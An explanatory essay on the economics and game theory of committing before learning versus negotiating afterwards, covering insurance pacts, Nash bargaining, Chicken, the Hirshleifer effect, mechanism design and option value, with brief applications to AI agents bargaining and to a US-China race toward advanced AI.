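# Committing before learning or negotiating afterwards

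## What does it mean to commit before learning?

Committing before learning means fixing what one will do, or what terms one will accept, before finding out something relevant to the choice. The alternative is to learn first and negotiate afterwards. People commit early when they buy insurance, and they negotiate afterwards when they settle a lawsuit over an accident. Economists, game theorists and moral philosophers have studied this choice, and more recently so have researchers who ask how AI systems might bargain with one another.

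Ruth and Omar are neighbours whose houses stand on either side of a drainage ditch. In a wet year the ditch floods one cellar or the other, and repairing a cellar costs 100 units. They can agree in September, while the ground is dry, that whoever escapes the water will pay half of the other's bill. Or they can wait until a cellar has flooded, when one of them will be asking for 50 units and the other will have little reason to pay.

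### Three stages of information

Economists distinguish three stages at which people can make or judge an agreement. At the *ex ante* stage, nobody has learned anything yet, as with Ruth and Omar in September. At the *interim* stage, each party has learned its own private facts. Suppose that in October both neighbours have their walls inspected and keep the reports to themselves. Ruth now knows that her wall has a crack, and Omar knows that his is sound. At the *ex post* stage, everyone knows everything relevant, as Ruth and Omar do once the flood has come and the repair bill has arrived.

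Game theorists formalize this with a Bayesian game, in which each player has a "type" that represents whatever the player privately knows. *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, links each stage to a different way of valuing a course of action.

| Stage | Knows own type? | Knows the other's type? | What the player looks at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ex ante | No | No | Average payoff over all the types both players might have |
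| Interim | Yes | No | Average payoff over the other's possible types, given one's own |
| Ex post | Yes | Yes | The actual payoff |

The averages depend on both players starting from the same probabilities, which the notes describe as a strong assumption. Real neighbours may disagree about how likely a flood is.

The same agreement can look good at one stage and bad at another. In September both neighbours may like the half-and-half pact. In October Ruth likes it more than before and Omar likes it less. After a flood the dry neighbour would rather not have signed. For this reason, *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) uses six concepts of efficiency, where textbook economics uses one. The concepts differ in the stage at which people's welfare is assessed and in whether they allow for people hiding or misreporting what they know.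 *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines a further complication, which is that bargaining at the interim stage itself reveals information. If Ruth suddenly presses for the pact in October, Omar may well guess about the crack.

So far "learning" has covered how the world turns out, such as whether the ditch overflows and on which side, and one's own private situation, such as the state of a wall. But Ruth may also learn what Omar has done or committed to. He may have raised the bank on his side of the ditch, or signed a policy with his insurer that forbids him to contribute to anyone else's repairs. This differs from learning about the weather, because Omar may have acted precisely so that Ruth would find out.

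*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) isolates this third sort of learning by assuming that neither side has private information. Before two AI agents bargain over a disputed resource, each decides which commitments to make, when to make them, and how much to find out about the other's commitments first. An agent may even close the channel through which it would hear of them. If Omar knows that Ruth isn't opening his letters, he gains nothing by writing to her that he will never pay. DiGiovanni adds that closing the channel is risky because the other side may try the same thing.

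### What makes a commitment credible

A plan is what somebody intends to do, and they can drop it at any time. Game theorists use "strategy" for a complete plan, with an action for every situation the player might observe. A promise is a plan that somebody has told to another person. A commitment is a step that removes or penalises a person's own later options, so that others can rely on what that person will do. If Omar intends to pay half of Ruth's bill, he has a plan, and if he tells her so, he has made a promise. He has committed himself if he deposits 50 units with a lawyer who must release them to Ruth if her cellar floods.

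The extra step matters because of a problem central to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). As Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, people make promises and threats to influence what someone else does, but once that person has acted, carrying them out may only leave the maker worse off. The other person can foresee this and ignore the promise or threat. A commitment is credible when the other party has good reason to expect its maker to carry it out even when doing so would leave the maker worse off.

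The obvious source of credibility is enforcement. Ruth and Omar can sign a contract and let a court hold them to it. Myerson accepts this as an easy answer but points out that something must also commit judges and officials to punish those who break contracts and no one else. His answer is that officials have a privileged position, which they would lose if they abandoned their role. Great powers don't even have a court to enforce their agreements with each other.

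Reputation can make a promise believable when there is no court to enforce it, as Myerson shows with two games played in sequence. In round one, two players get 30 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the friendly one gets 0. Played alone, this game is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does. In round two, mutual friendliness gives each player 50 and mutual aggression gives each 20, while a friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets 0 and the aggressor gets 40. Each player's best reply is now to match the other, so they could settle into either mutual friendliness or mutual aggression. This makes it believable for a player to say, "I will be friendly tomorrow if you are friendly today, and otherwise not." A player who betrays the other gains 20 today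 (50 instead of 30) but loses 30 tomorrow (20 instead of 50). If round two were another prisoners' dilemma, the promise would not be believable, because neither player would have a reason to be friendly in the last round.

A party can also destroy its own options. The standard example is the general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they can't retreat. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to the two economists' Nobel prize, gives the milder examples of owners who send a manager with limited powers to negotiate and politicians who make public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Such a move achieves more the harder it is to undo, because an adversary will not concede much to a commitment that its maker can easily reverse.

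A newer option is to let the other side read the software that will make the decision. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input, and the programs then choose the moves. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* when neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Readable code helps only a reader who can work out what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this by asking models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoners' dilemma would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model they tested, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, even with comments and telling class names removed. Models did worse on programs that use random numbers. Even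 a skilled reader also needs a guarantee that the submitted code is the code that runs.

Programs that read each other also make it easy to write a *conditional commitment*, one whose content depends on what the other party does or has committed to. People make these too, as when someone says, "I will dig out my half of the ditch if you have committed to digging out yours."

### Valuing gambles and dividing gains

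Before the rainy season Ruth and Omar are comparing gambles, so they need a way to value them. The usual measure is *expected utility*. Each outcome has a utility, a number that reflects how much the person wants it, and a gamble's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. In this theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derives utilities from a few assumptions about preferences. A person can rank any two prospects, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and replacing one part of a gamble with something equally desirable leaves the whole gamble equally desirable. Like degrees of temperature, utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the preferences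 they describe.

Utility need not be proportional to money. Suppose Omar's utility is the square root of the amount he receives, and someone offers him a coin toss that pays 100 units or nothing, an average of 50. His expected utility is half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5, and a guaranteed 25 units would give him the same. So 25 units is his *certainty equivalent* for the gamble, the guaranteed amount he values as much as the gamble itself. A person whose certainty equivalent is below the average payout is *risk-averse*, which makes buying insurance attractive to them. Someone who values each extra unit equally, however much they already have, has a certainty equivalent of 50 and is risk-neutral.

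An agreement is a *Pareto improvement* on the alternative if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Whether it qualifies can also depend on the stage at which it is judged. A payment of 50 units from the dry neighbour to the wet one is not a Pareto improvement ex post, because the payer is worse off. But a September agreement that whichever neighbour stays dry will pay the other 50 units can be a Pareto improvement ex ante, if both neighbours judge it by expected utility.

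Whether an agreement is an improvement depends on what would happen without it. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and the *surplus* is what an agreement creates beyond it. Suppose a telephone company offers Ruth and Omar 100 units for the right to lay a cable across both gardens, but only if they first agree how to split the money. If they can't agree, Ruth can rent out her strip alone for 20 units and Omar gets nothing. The disagreement point is 20 for Ruth and 0 for Omar, and the surplus is 80.

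For such cases, Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, measured in utility. If both are risk-neutral and Ruth receives *x*, the product is (*x* − 20)(100 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 60. Ruth gets 60 and Omar 40, so each gains 40 and the product is 1,600. An even split of the 100 units would give gains of 30 and 50, with a product of 1,500. If Omar instead has the square-root utility from before, the product becomes (*x* − 20)√(100 − *x*), which is largest at about *x* = 73. Omar's risk aversion reduces his share by about 13 units because the risk of ending up with nothing matters more to him than the chance of a larger share.

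Nash derived the rule from conditions that a solution should meet. No other available bargain may be better for both parties. If the situation is symmetrical, the parties should gain equally. Removing bargains that the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice. The product rule is the only one that meets these conditions and gives the same result however each person's utilities are rescaled. Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery, so a fair bargain may leave only one of them better off in the end. But the theory assumes equally skilled bargainers who fully know each other's preferences, so it does not apply to the October situation, with its two sealed reports.

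The rule takes the disagreement point as given and leaves out tactics, which were Schelling's subject. Suppose Ruth signs a paper that would cost her a fortune if she ever accepted less than 90 units, and shows it to Omar. He can now have 10 units or nothing, so he is better off accepting 10. But if Omar has meanwhile signed a similar paper with a floor of 60, their demands total 150 units, more than the 100 available, so the company keeps its money and both neighbours end up at the disagreement point.

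### The game of Chicken

The standard model of such a clash is Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each chooses whether to dare, which means driving on, or to swerve. Each would like to drive on while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with the row driver's number first in each cell:

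| | Column driver dares | Column driver swerves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row driver dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Row driver swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The best reply to a driver who dares is to swerve (1 beats −9), and the best reply to a driver who swerves is to dare (5 beats 3). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves. Each is a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If the other driver dares with probability *p*, daring brings 5 − 14*p* on average and swerving brings 3 − 2*p*, which are equal when *p* is 1/6. Each driver then expects about 2.67, less than the 3 they would get if both simply swerved, and they crash one time in 36.

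Nothing in the table determines which driver should give way, so the disagreement point is itself in dispute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider an offer to toss a coin for who dares and who swerves, which is worth 3 to each driver. If each driver is confident that the other will swerve, both expect 5 without the coin toss and reject the offer.

A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window commits herself to daring, which leaves the other driver with 1 for swerving and −9 for daring. If she could instead make a conditional commitment to dare if and only if the other dares, the other would get −9 for daring and 3 for swerving, and both would swerve. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences applies the same reasoning to two countries that can each mobilise troops over a disputed territory, where a commitment to mobilise only in response can keep both from mobilising. If both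 drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither learns of the other's commitment before making their own, and they crash. The essay *The Commitment Races problem* uses this example to illustrate the danger that rational agents will rush to commit first.

### Why the timing is hard to choose

People who agree early can give something up in the cases where they do well in return for help in the cases where they do badly. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with insuring a house against lightning. The owner and insurer can both gain from a contract made before a strike, but afterwards it is too late to insure against that strike. An early agreement can also protect whoever turns out to be weak, because the strong party has already signed.

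Waiting lets Ruth and Omar fit the terms to the facts. In September they don't know what a repair will cost, or whether the water will come from the ditch or from a pipe that one of them neglected. They may not yet have thought hard about what they owe each other, and a pact strong enough to stop the lucky neighbour from backing out will also bind them both to any mistakes they made in it.

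## What is gained by agreeing before the outcome is known?

If a forecaster offered to announce in September whose cellar will flood, Ruth and Omar would be better off refusing. Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that risk-averse people who have not yet traded would pay to keep such news from coming out, because it would destroy the insurance they could have given one another. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) credits Jacques Drèze with noticing it first.

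An example in Forethought's essay on early agreements gives a sense of the amounts, and it carries over to the ditch. Let each neighbour own 100 units, and let the flood destroy 75 units on one side or the other, with equal chances. Both neighbours have square-root utility. Without a pact, the expected utility of each is

½ × √100 + ½ × √25 = 7.5

If the neighbours agree to pool what is left and halve it, each ends up with 62.5 units whichever side floods, which gives a utility of √62.5, or about 7.91. The original gamble has a certainty equivalent of 56.25 units, so the pact is worth 6.25 units to each of them.

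If the forecaster speaks before the neighbours sign, the one who will stay dry has no reason to give up 37.5 units, and the pact falls through. The day before the announcement, each neighbour therefore again faces an even chance of 100 units or 25, with an expected utility of 7.5. Each would pay up to 6.25 units to keep the forecaster silent, even though the forecast doesn't affect the flood.

Hatchondo collects some real-world examples. In a survey of people with relatives who had a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, 57 per cent turned down a free genetic test, and one of the reasons they gave was that they might lose their health insurance. In January and April 2001 the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates without waiting for its scheduled meetings. Trading in interest-rate futures usually rose on the day before a scheduled meeting, but it did not rise before the two surprise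 cuts, so anyone who had planned to hedge missed the chance. Neither example isolates the effect, because people also avoid genetic tests for other reasons and some of the usual trading before meetings may be speculation.

The forecast can harm Ruth and Omar only if they hear it before signing the pact. Once they have signed, the pact leaves each of them with 62.5 units in any case. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that people in markets who have already traded to the positions they want have no reason to oppose the release of news.

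He also found that a person who hears the news alone can profit from it even when it is worthless to the community. In his example, everyone owns the same amounts of corn, and nobody yet knows which of two states of the world will occur. Public news leaves everyone's expected utility at 9.54, since they all hold the same claims and have nobody to trade with. Someone who secretly learns the truth can raise their own expected utility to 10.21 by selling claims that will turn out worthless, and to 10.88 by speculating. Omar has a similar reason to look for a private forecast before signing, and if Ruth suspects he has one, she will wonder why he still wants the pact.

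### Sharing a prize before anyone has won it

The main calculation in Forethought's essay, by Fin Moorhouse, deals with a much larger risk. In its scenario, the United States and China are approaching an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both sides put the probability of an American win at *p*.

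Moorhouse assumes that each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as valuable as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning then has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0, and the United States' expected utility is 4*p*. Its certainty equivalent is the amount whose logarithm is 4*p*, which is 10^(4*p*) units. China's is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). Each side will accept any agreement that guarantees it more than its certainty equivalent, and what remains of the 10,000 units is the surplus:

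*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Probability of an American win | US certainty equivalent | China's certainty equivalent | Surplus | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

At even odds, both sides prefer any division that gives each of them more than 1 per cent. Both would accept an equal split if *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. When *p* is 0.99, the United States wants at least 91 per cent, and China will settle for almost nothing.

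The surplus also tends to fall as the two sides learn who is ahead. Suppose they now put the chance of an American win at 0.8, and next year's news will move it to either 0.7 or 0.9. The two moves must be equally likely, because if the sides expected their estimate to rise or fall on average, they would have changed it already. (A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is a *martingale*.) Today the surplus is 8,409 units. A move to 0.7 would raise it to 9,353 and a move to 0.9 would lower it to 6,016, for an average of 7,685. The drop is larger because the American certainty equivalent, 10^(4*p*), climbs ever more steeply. It rises by 2,396 units from 0.8 to 0.9 but falls by only 954 from 0.8 to 0.7. The surplus curve bends downwards at every value of *p*, so the expected surplus falls whatever the starting odds.

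Moorhouse finds that waiting favours the leader on average, at least if the two sides always share the surplus equally. The weaker side would therefore rather agree now, even though its luck might turn. With *p* at 0.8, an agreement now would give the United States its certainty equivalent of 1,585 units plus half the surplus, or 5,789 in all, and China would get 4,211. Next year the American share would be either 5,308 or 6,989, an average of 6,148, which is 359 units more than it would get now.

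China can still make waiting unattractive by offering the United States 6,148 units today. A risk-averse United States prefers a guaranteed 6,148 to a gamble with the same average. China keeps a guaranteed 3,852, which it prefers to next year's gamble between 4,692 and 3,011. So both sides always prefer some agreement today to the one they expect to reach later.

The expected fall in the surplus, 724 units in this example, overstates the loss from a year's delay if the two sides are sure to agree in the end. They would still have 10,000 units to divide next year, and would have lost only the certainty about their shares. That uncertainty lowers their combined certainty equivalent by about 150 units. The loss from delay becomes large when the race might end before they agree, because a winner who already controls everything has nothing to gain from sharing.

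### What the gains depend on

The table assumes that both sides believe the same odds, but rivals often disagree. If the odds are really even but each side gives itself a 90 per cent chance of winning, each wants at least 3,981 units, and the surplus shrinks from 9,800 units to 2,038. If each is more than about 92.5 per cent confident of winning, both insist on more than half and no division will satisfy them. News can then make an agreement easier by bringing the two estimates closer together. Hatchondo finds something similar in a model of a financial market, where poorer investors should sell risky assets to richer ones but tend to be more optimistic about those assets and keep them. Better information narrows the disagreement, and in some versions of the model this benefit outweighs the harm from the Hirshleifer effect.

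The result also depends heavily on risk aversion. If both powers valued every unit equally, each side's certainty equivalent would be its average payoff. The two averages would add up to the whole prize, so there would be no surplus at any odds. With square-root utility, each side would value the even gamble at about 2,550 units, leaving a surplus of roughly 4,900, half the surplus under logarithmic utility. Moorhouse assumes logarithmic utility rather than estimating how either government weighs risk, so the 98 per cent figure is limited evidence on its own.

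Parties who don't mind risk can still gain from an early agreement if they value resources differently in different circumstances. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Ava and Ben each hold 50 units. A certain moral theory has a 10 per cent chance of proving correct, in which case Ava thinks each unit can do 100 times as much good. Ben values units equally either way. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it isn't. His average holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. They couldn't make this trade after learning whether the theory is correct, because one of them would have nothing to offer in return.

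Early news is also useful when somebody can act on it. Suppose a flood warning gives the neighbour at risk time to carry things upstairs. If this saves more than about 9 of the 75 units, both neighbours would rather have the warning and no pact than the pact and no warning. Hirshleifer also recognised that when people can still choose what to produce, public news lets them invest in what will be useful, and that this benefit can outweigh the lost insurance. Neighbours who sign first and hear the forecast afterwards get both the insurance and the benefit of the warning, unless the news would have changed which terms were worth signing.

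*Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) drops the assumption made so far that the lucky party will pay. In its model, countries insure one another against bad years, but any country can walk away and live on its own income from then on. A country has the most to gain by leaving when it is having a good year. Each country receives a public and a private forecast of its next income. A country with a poor private forecast has reason to pretend it is good, because countries that could easily manage alone get better terms. The contract therefore has to pay countries to admit poor prospects, which uses up resources.

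A more accurate public forecast removes some insurance, as Hirshleifer predicted, but it also makes it easier to find out how willing a country is to share. Denderski and Stoltenberg prove that better public forecasts improve risk sharing overall when private forecasts are accurate enough. In their model, fitted to data on 70 countries, having countries publish what they privately know improves risk sharing about ten times as much as better forecasts from the International Monetary Fund do. The raw data are less clear. Countries with middling public data share risk least, and those with poor data do about as well as those with good data. Denderski and Stoltenberg attribute this pattern mainly to differences in secrecy, which they infer from the model because nobody can observe them directly.

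### When each party knows its own position

Ruth and Omar's sealed inspection reports create a different problem from a public forecast, because each neighbour learns only about their own wall. To define a good agreement in such a case, Holmstrom and Myerson compare decision rules, which specify an outcome for every combination of types.

- A rule is *ex ante efficient* if no other rule would raise somebody's average payoff, taken over all the types they might turn out to be, without lowering anyone else's.
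- It is *interim efficient* if no other rule would help some type of some person without hurting any type of anybody.
- It is *ex post efficient* if no other rule would help somebody in some combination of types without hurting anybody in any combination.

A change that makes no type of any person worse off can't lower anyone's average payoff. Every ex ante efficient rule is therefore interim efficient, and by similar reasoning every interim efficient rule is ex post efficient. The reverse implications don't hold. For example, leaving one neighbour with 100 units and the other with 25 is ex post efficient but not ex ante efficient, because in September both would have preferred to pool.

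Each of the three also has a version restricted to rules that are *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each person does best by reporting their type honestly if the others do. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everybody, knowing their own type, votes against a rule that is efficient within this restriction, or *incentive-efficient*. Crawford shows that the information people reveal by bargaining after they learn their types need not leave them worse off. Under at least one way of organising the negotiation, they can reach the same incentive-efficient outcomes as people who committed beforehand.

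Private information is a particular problem when either party can refuse the deal and keep what they have. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates this with a single sale. Suppose Ruth owns a pump worth either 0 or 80 units to her and either 20 or 100 to Omar. Each neighbour's two possible values are equally likely, and each neighbour knows only their own value. A sale creates value unless the pump is worth 80 to Ruth and 20 to Omar.

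A mediator might ask both neighbours what the pump is worth to them and set the price halfway between their answers. If it is worth 0 to Ruth and she says so, she sells for 10 or 50, an average of 30. If she claims it is worth 80, she has an even chance of selling for 90 or not selling at all, an average of 45. So she exaggerates, and Omar has the same reason to understate his value. The mediator can remove this incentive by making exaggeration risky. In Myerson's best symmetrical plan, when one neighbour reports being eager and the other reluctant, the price is the reluctant neighbour's reported value, 20 or 80, and the sale goes ahead only five times in six. Overall, the neighbours miss a worthwhile sale in one case out of twelve, and their joint gain averages 33.3 units instead of the possible 35.

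They could get the full 35 by signing in September, before either knows what the pump will be worth to them. They agree to trade whenever one of them is eager and the other reluctant, at a price of 25 if Omar is the reluctant one and 75 if Ruth is. An eager Ruth now expects 37.5 units whether she is honest or exaggerates, so she has no reason to lie. But a reluctant Omar may have to pay 25 units for a pump worth 20 to him. Once he knows he is reluctant, he expects to lose 2.5 units and would refuse to sign. In September he expects 37.5 if he turns out eager and −2.5 if he turns out reluctant. The average is 17.5, which is more than the 16.7 he would get from the best plan available later, so he signs.

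Agreeing beforehand loosens the *participation constraint*, the requirement that everyone expects to do at least as well with the agreement as without it. When people sign after learning their types, this must hold for every type, including the most reluctant, but when they sign beforehand, it need only hold on average across the types each person might turn out to be. The mediator can then ask reluctant types to accept small losses, which make it possible to reward eager types for being honest.

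### How much the right to refuse can cost

In Myerson's example, each trader has only two possible values, and a well-chosen plan comes close to the ideal. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider values that can fall anywhere in a range. They assume that the two values are independent, that the buyer's and seller's ranges overlap, that both traders are risk-neutral, and that no outsider adds money. They prove that if both traders know their own values and either may refuse to take part, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

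This covers every procedure, from haggling to sealed bids, because of the *revelation principle*. A mediator could replace any procedure by collecting honest reports in private, working out what each person would rationally have done in it, and carrying out the result. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by behaving differently in the original procedure. So it is enough to show that no plan with honest reporting can succeed.

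Suppose the pump is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 units to each neighbour. If it always went to whoever valued it more, the average gain would be 16.7 units. But the plan must also reward both neighbours for reporting their values honestly. If Omar values the pump at 60, he can pretend to value it at 59, so the plan must leave him slightly better off than if he really valued it at 59. These rewards build up from the lowest value to the highest and average 16.7 units for Omar. The same reasoning gives 16.7 for Ruth. The sale produces only half of the 33.3 units needed, and Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that an outsider would have to supply the missing 16.7.

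Without a subsidy, the best the neighbours can do is to trade only when Omar's value exceeds Ruth's by at least 25 units. They can achieve this with a simple auction in which both write down a price at the same time and, if Omar's is higher, he buys the pump at the average of the two. In equilibrium, Ruth asks for 25 units plus two-thirds of her value, and Omar offers 8.3 units plus two-thirds of his. If the pump is worth 40 to her and 60 to him, she asks for 51.7 and he offers 48.3, so they miss a sale that would have gained them 20 units in total.

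On a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of size *d* in Omar's favour has probability density 1 − *d*. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Sales with a gap of at least 1/4 contribute 9/64, or 27/32 of that maximum, so the neighbours lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains. They miss a much larger share of the worthwhile sales, 7 out of 16, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

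If they sign in September, they can have all of it. Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, devised what economists call the *expected-externality mechanism*. It charges each person for the average effect of their report on everybody else. For the pump, Omar reports a value *b* and Ruth a value *s*, the pump goes to whoever reports more, and whether or not it changes hands Omar pays Ruth

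25 + (*b*² − *s*²)/200

If the sum is negative, Ruth pays Omar. Raising his report by one unit costs Omar an extra *b*/100. It also raises his chance of getting the pump by 1 in 100, and in that additional case Ruth values the pump at about *b*. The extra payment therefore matches what she loses on average from his higher report. He gains by raising his report up to his true value and loses by going higher, so he does best to report his true value. The same holds for Ruth.

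In September, each neighbour expects to gain 8.3 units from the contract, compared with about 7 from the best procedure available later. If the pump is worth 40 to Ruth and 60 to Omar, he now gets it and pays her 35. She is 5 units worse off than if she had kept it, but he is 25 better off. As Myerson and Satterthwaite point out, somebody who knows their own value may expect to lose from such a mechanism. Here, Omar expects to lose if he values the pump at less than about 41 units, and Ruth does if she values it at more than about 59. The September contract works only if it still binds them after they learn their values.

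The agreement also has to come early enough. If Omar has already tried a similar pump and knows he doesn't much want one, he will refuse the contract, and Ruth can take his refusal as a sign that his value is low. Private information doesn't always make early signing necessary, though. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. If the price is fixed at 2 and either may refuse, they trade exactly when there is something to gain. But if every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, the impossibility result applies again.

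## What is lost by deciding too early?

Ruth and Omar had reason to silence the forecaster because her news would have ended their pact, but someone who decides alone has no such reason. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

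Suppose Ruth wants to protect her own cellar but doesn't know whether the water comes over the bank of the ditch, which a higher bank would stop, or up through the ground, which a drain would stop. The right work is worth 100 units to her and the wrong work 60. If the two causes are equally likely and she chooses now, she expects 80. A free surveyor who always finds the cause would raise this to 100, and one who is right three times in four would raise it to 90. If Ruth were already 90 per cent sure that the water comes up through the ground, the second surveyor would make no difference. Even if that surveyor reported that the water comes over the bank, she would still be 75 per cent sure that it comes up through the ground. She would therefore lay the drain anyway and expect 96 with or without the report.

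The general proof is short. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability of evidence *k* multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that evidence. Someone who chooses now must pick one act to cover every possible piece of evidence. Someone who looks first can pick a separate act for each:

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

Choosing an act after seeing the evidence can't give a lower expected value than choosing one beforehand, because a person who has seen the evidence can still choose the act they would have chosen without it. The expected value is higher whenever no single act is best for all the evidence that might turn up.

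Skyrms spells out the assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking at something must not change it, as it does in the film where Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is. The person must also expect to revise their beliefs correctly and then choose the best act, which rules out a compulsive loser who learns the truth and picks the worst act.

The theorem also depends on judging acts by what they cause. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the player to take that box alone and leave a second box with a visible $1,000. A player who judges acts by what they are evidence for will take only the closed box, but will refuse to look inside it first, even for free. After looking, the player would take both boxes whatever they saw, so choosing to look is evidence that the closed box is empty.

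### When other people know what you know

Other people's reactions can make free information harmful. In *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) repeat an example in which two players guess the colour of a card aloud, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player contradicts the first, and each wins $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2.

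The first player loses a dollar even if he alone sees the card, provided that the second player knows he has seen it, because he names the true colour and she copies him. If he could look in secret, she would still contradict him and he would collect $6.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that such examples compare the equilibria of two different games. He proves that if both situations are part of one larger game, a player can't end up worse off when only his own information improves. The theorem doesn't help the first player if he can't look without being seen. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, more information never hurts the player who gets it, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel confirm for a wide class of such games. But people considering an agreement can usually both gain from it, so they can both lose out if they don't reach one.

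Knowing all the facts can also leave someone guessing about what a partner will do. In an example from *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020), two players decide separately whether to invest in a project. If both invest, each receives the project's value. A player who invests alone receives that value minus 1, and a player who stays out receives 0. The value is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. One player knows the value. The other sees only a signal, which is bad when the value is −1, good when it is 2, and equally likely to be bad or good when it is 0.75.

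In the only equilibrium, the informed player invests when the value is 0.75 or 2, while the poorly informed player follows the signal. At 0.75, the informed player therefore invests alone half the time and averages 0.25, while the poorly informed player averages 0.375. They do equally well at the other two values. Awaya and Krishna prove that the poorly informed player can still do better when the value varies continuously. This result compares two players in the same game, so it doesn't mean that the informed player would gain by knowing less.

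### Waiting before a step that can't be undone

Even a lone decision-maker usually gives something up by waiting, such as a year's use of the drain. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends largely on whether the decision can be reversed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a natural area that somebody wants to develop. If the area stays wild this year, developers can still build next year, but they can't restore it once they have built. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should count the lost chance to act on later information against building now. Economists call the value of keeping that chance *option value*.

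Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) gives an example. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever, starting at once. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected income is worth $2,200 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $600. A firm that waits a year can choose not to build if the price falls. If the price rises, it builds and makes a profit of $1,700 next year, which is worth $1,545 today. Since the chance of a rise is one half, the expected profit from waiting is $773. This is $173 more than from building now, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale.

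If the firm could return the factory for a full refund when the price fell, building now would be worth about $827 and waiting would be a mistake.

Option value doesn't justify taking more precautions of every kind. Immordino (2000), in *Self-Protection, Information and the Precautionary Principle*, finds that the prospect of better information can raise or lower what people should spend today on protecting themselves. It always lowers that amount for people whose aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are.

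### One contract for both causes

Suppose Ruth and Omar face the surveyor's problem as well as the decision about their flood pact. They have to choose together between the bank and the drain, and the right work is worth 100 units to them jointly and the wrong work 60. A survey in October will show the cause, but also whose cellar is about to flood, which would end any chance of insurance (the Hirshleifer effect). Let *G* be their joint gain from sharing the flood risk. For simplicity, assume they don't mind the risk of choosing the wrong work.

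- If they fix everything in September, they expect 80 + *G*.
- If they wait for the survey, they get 100.

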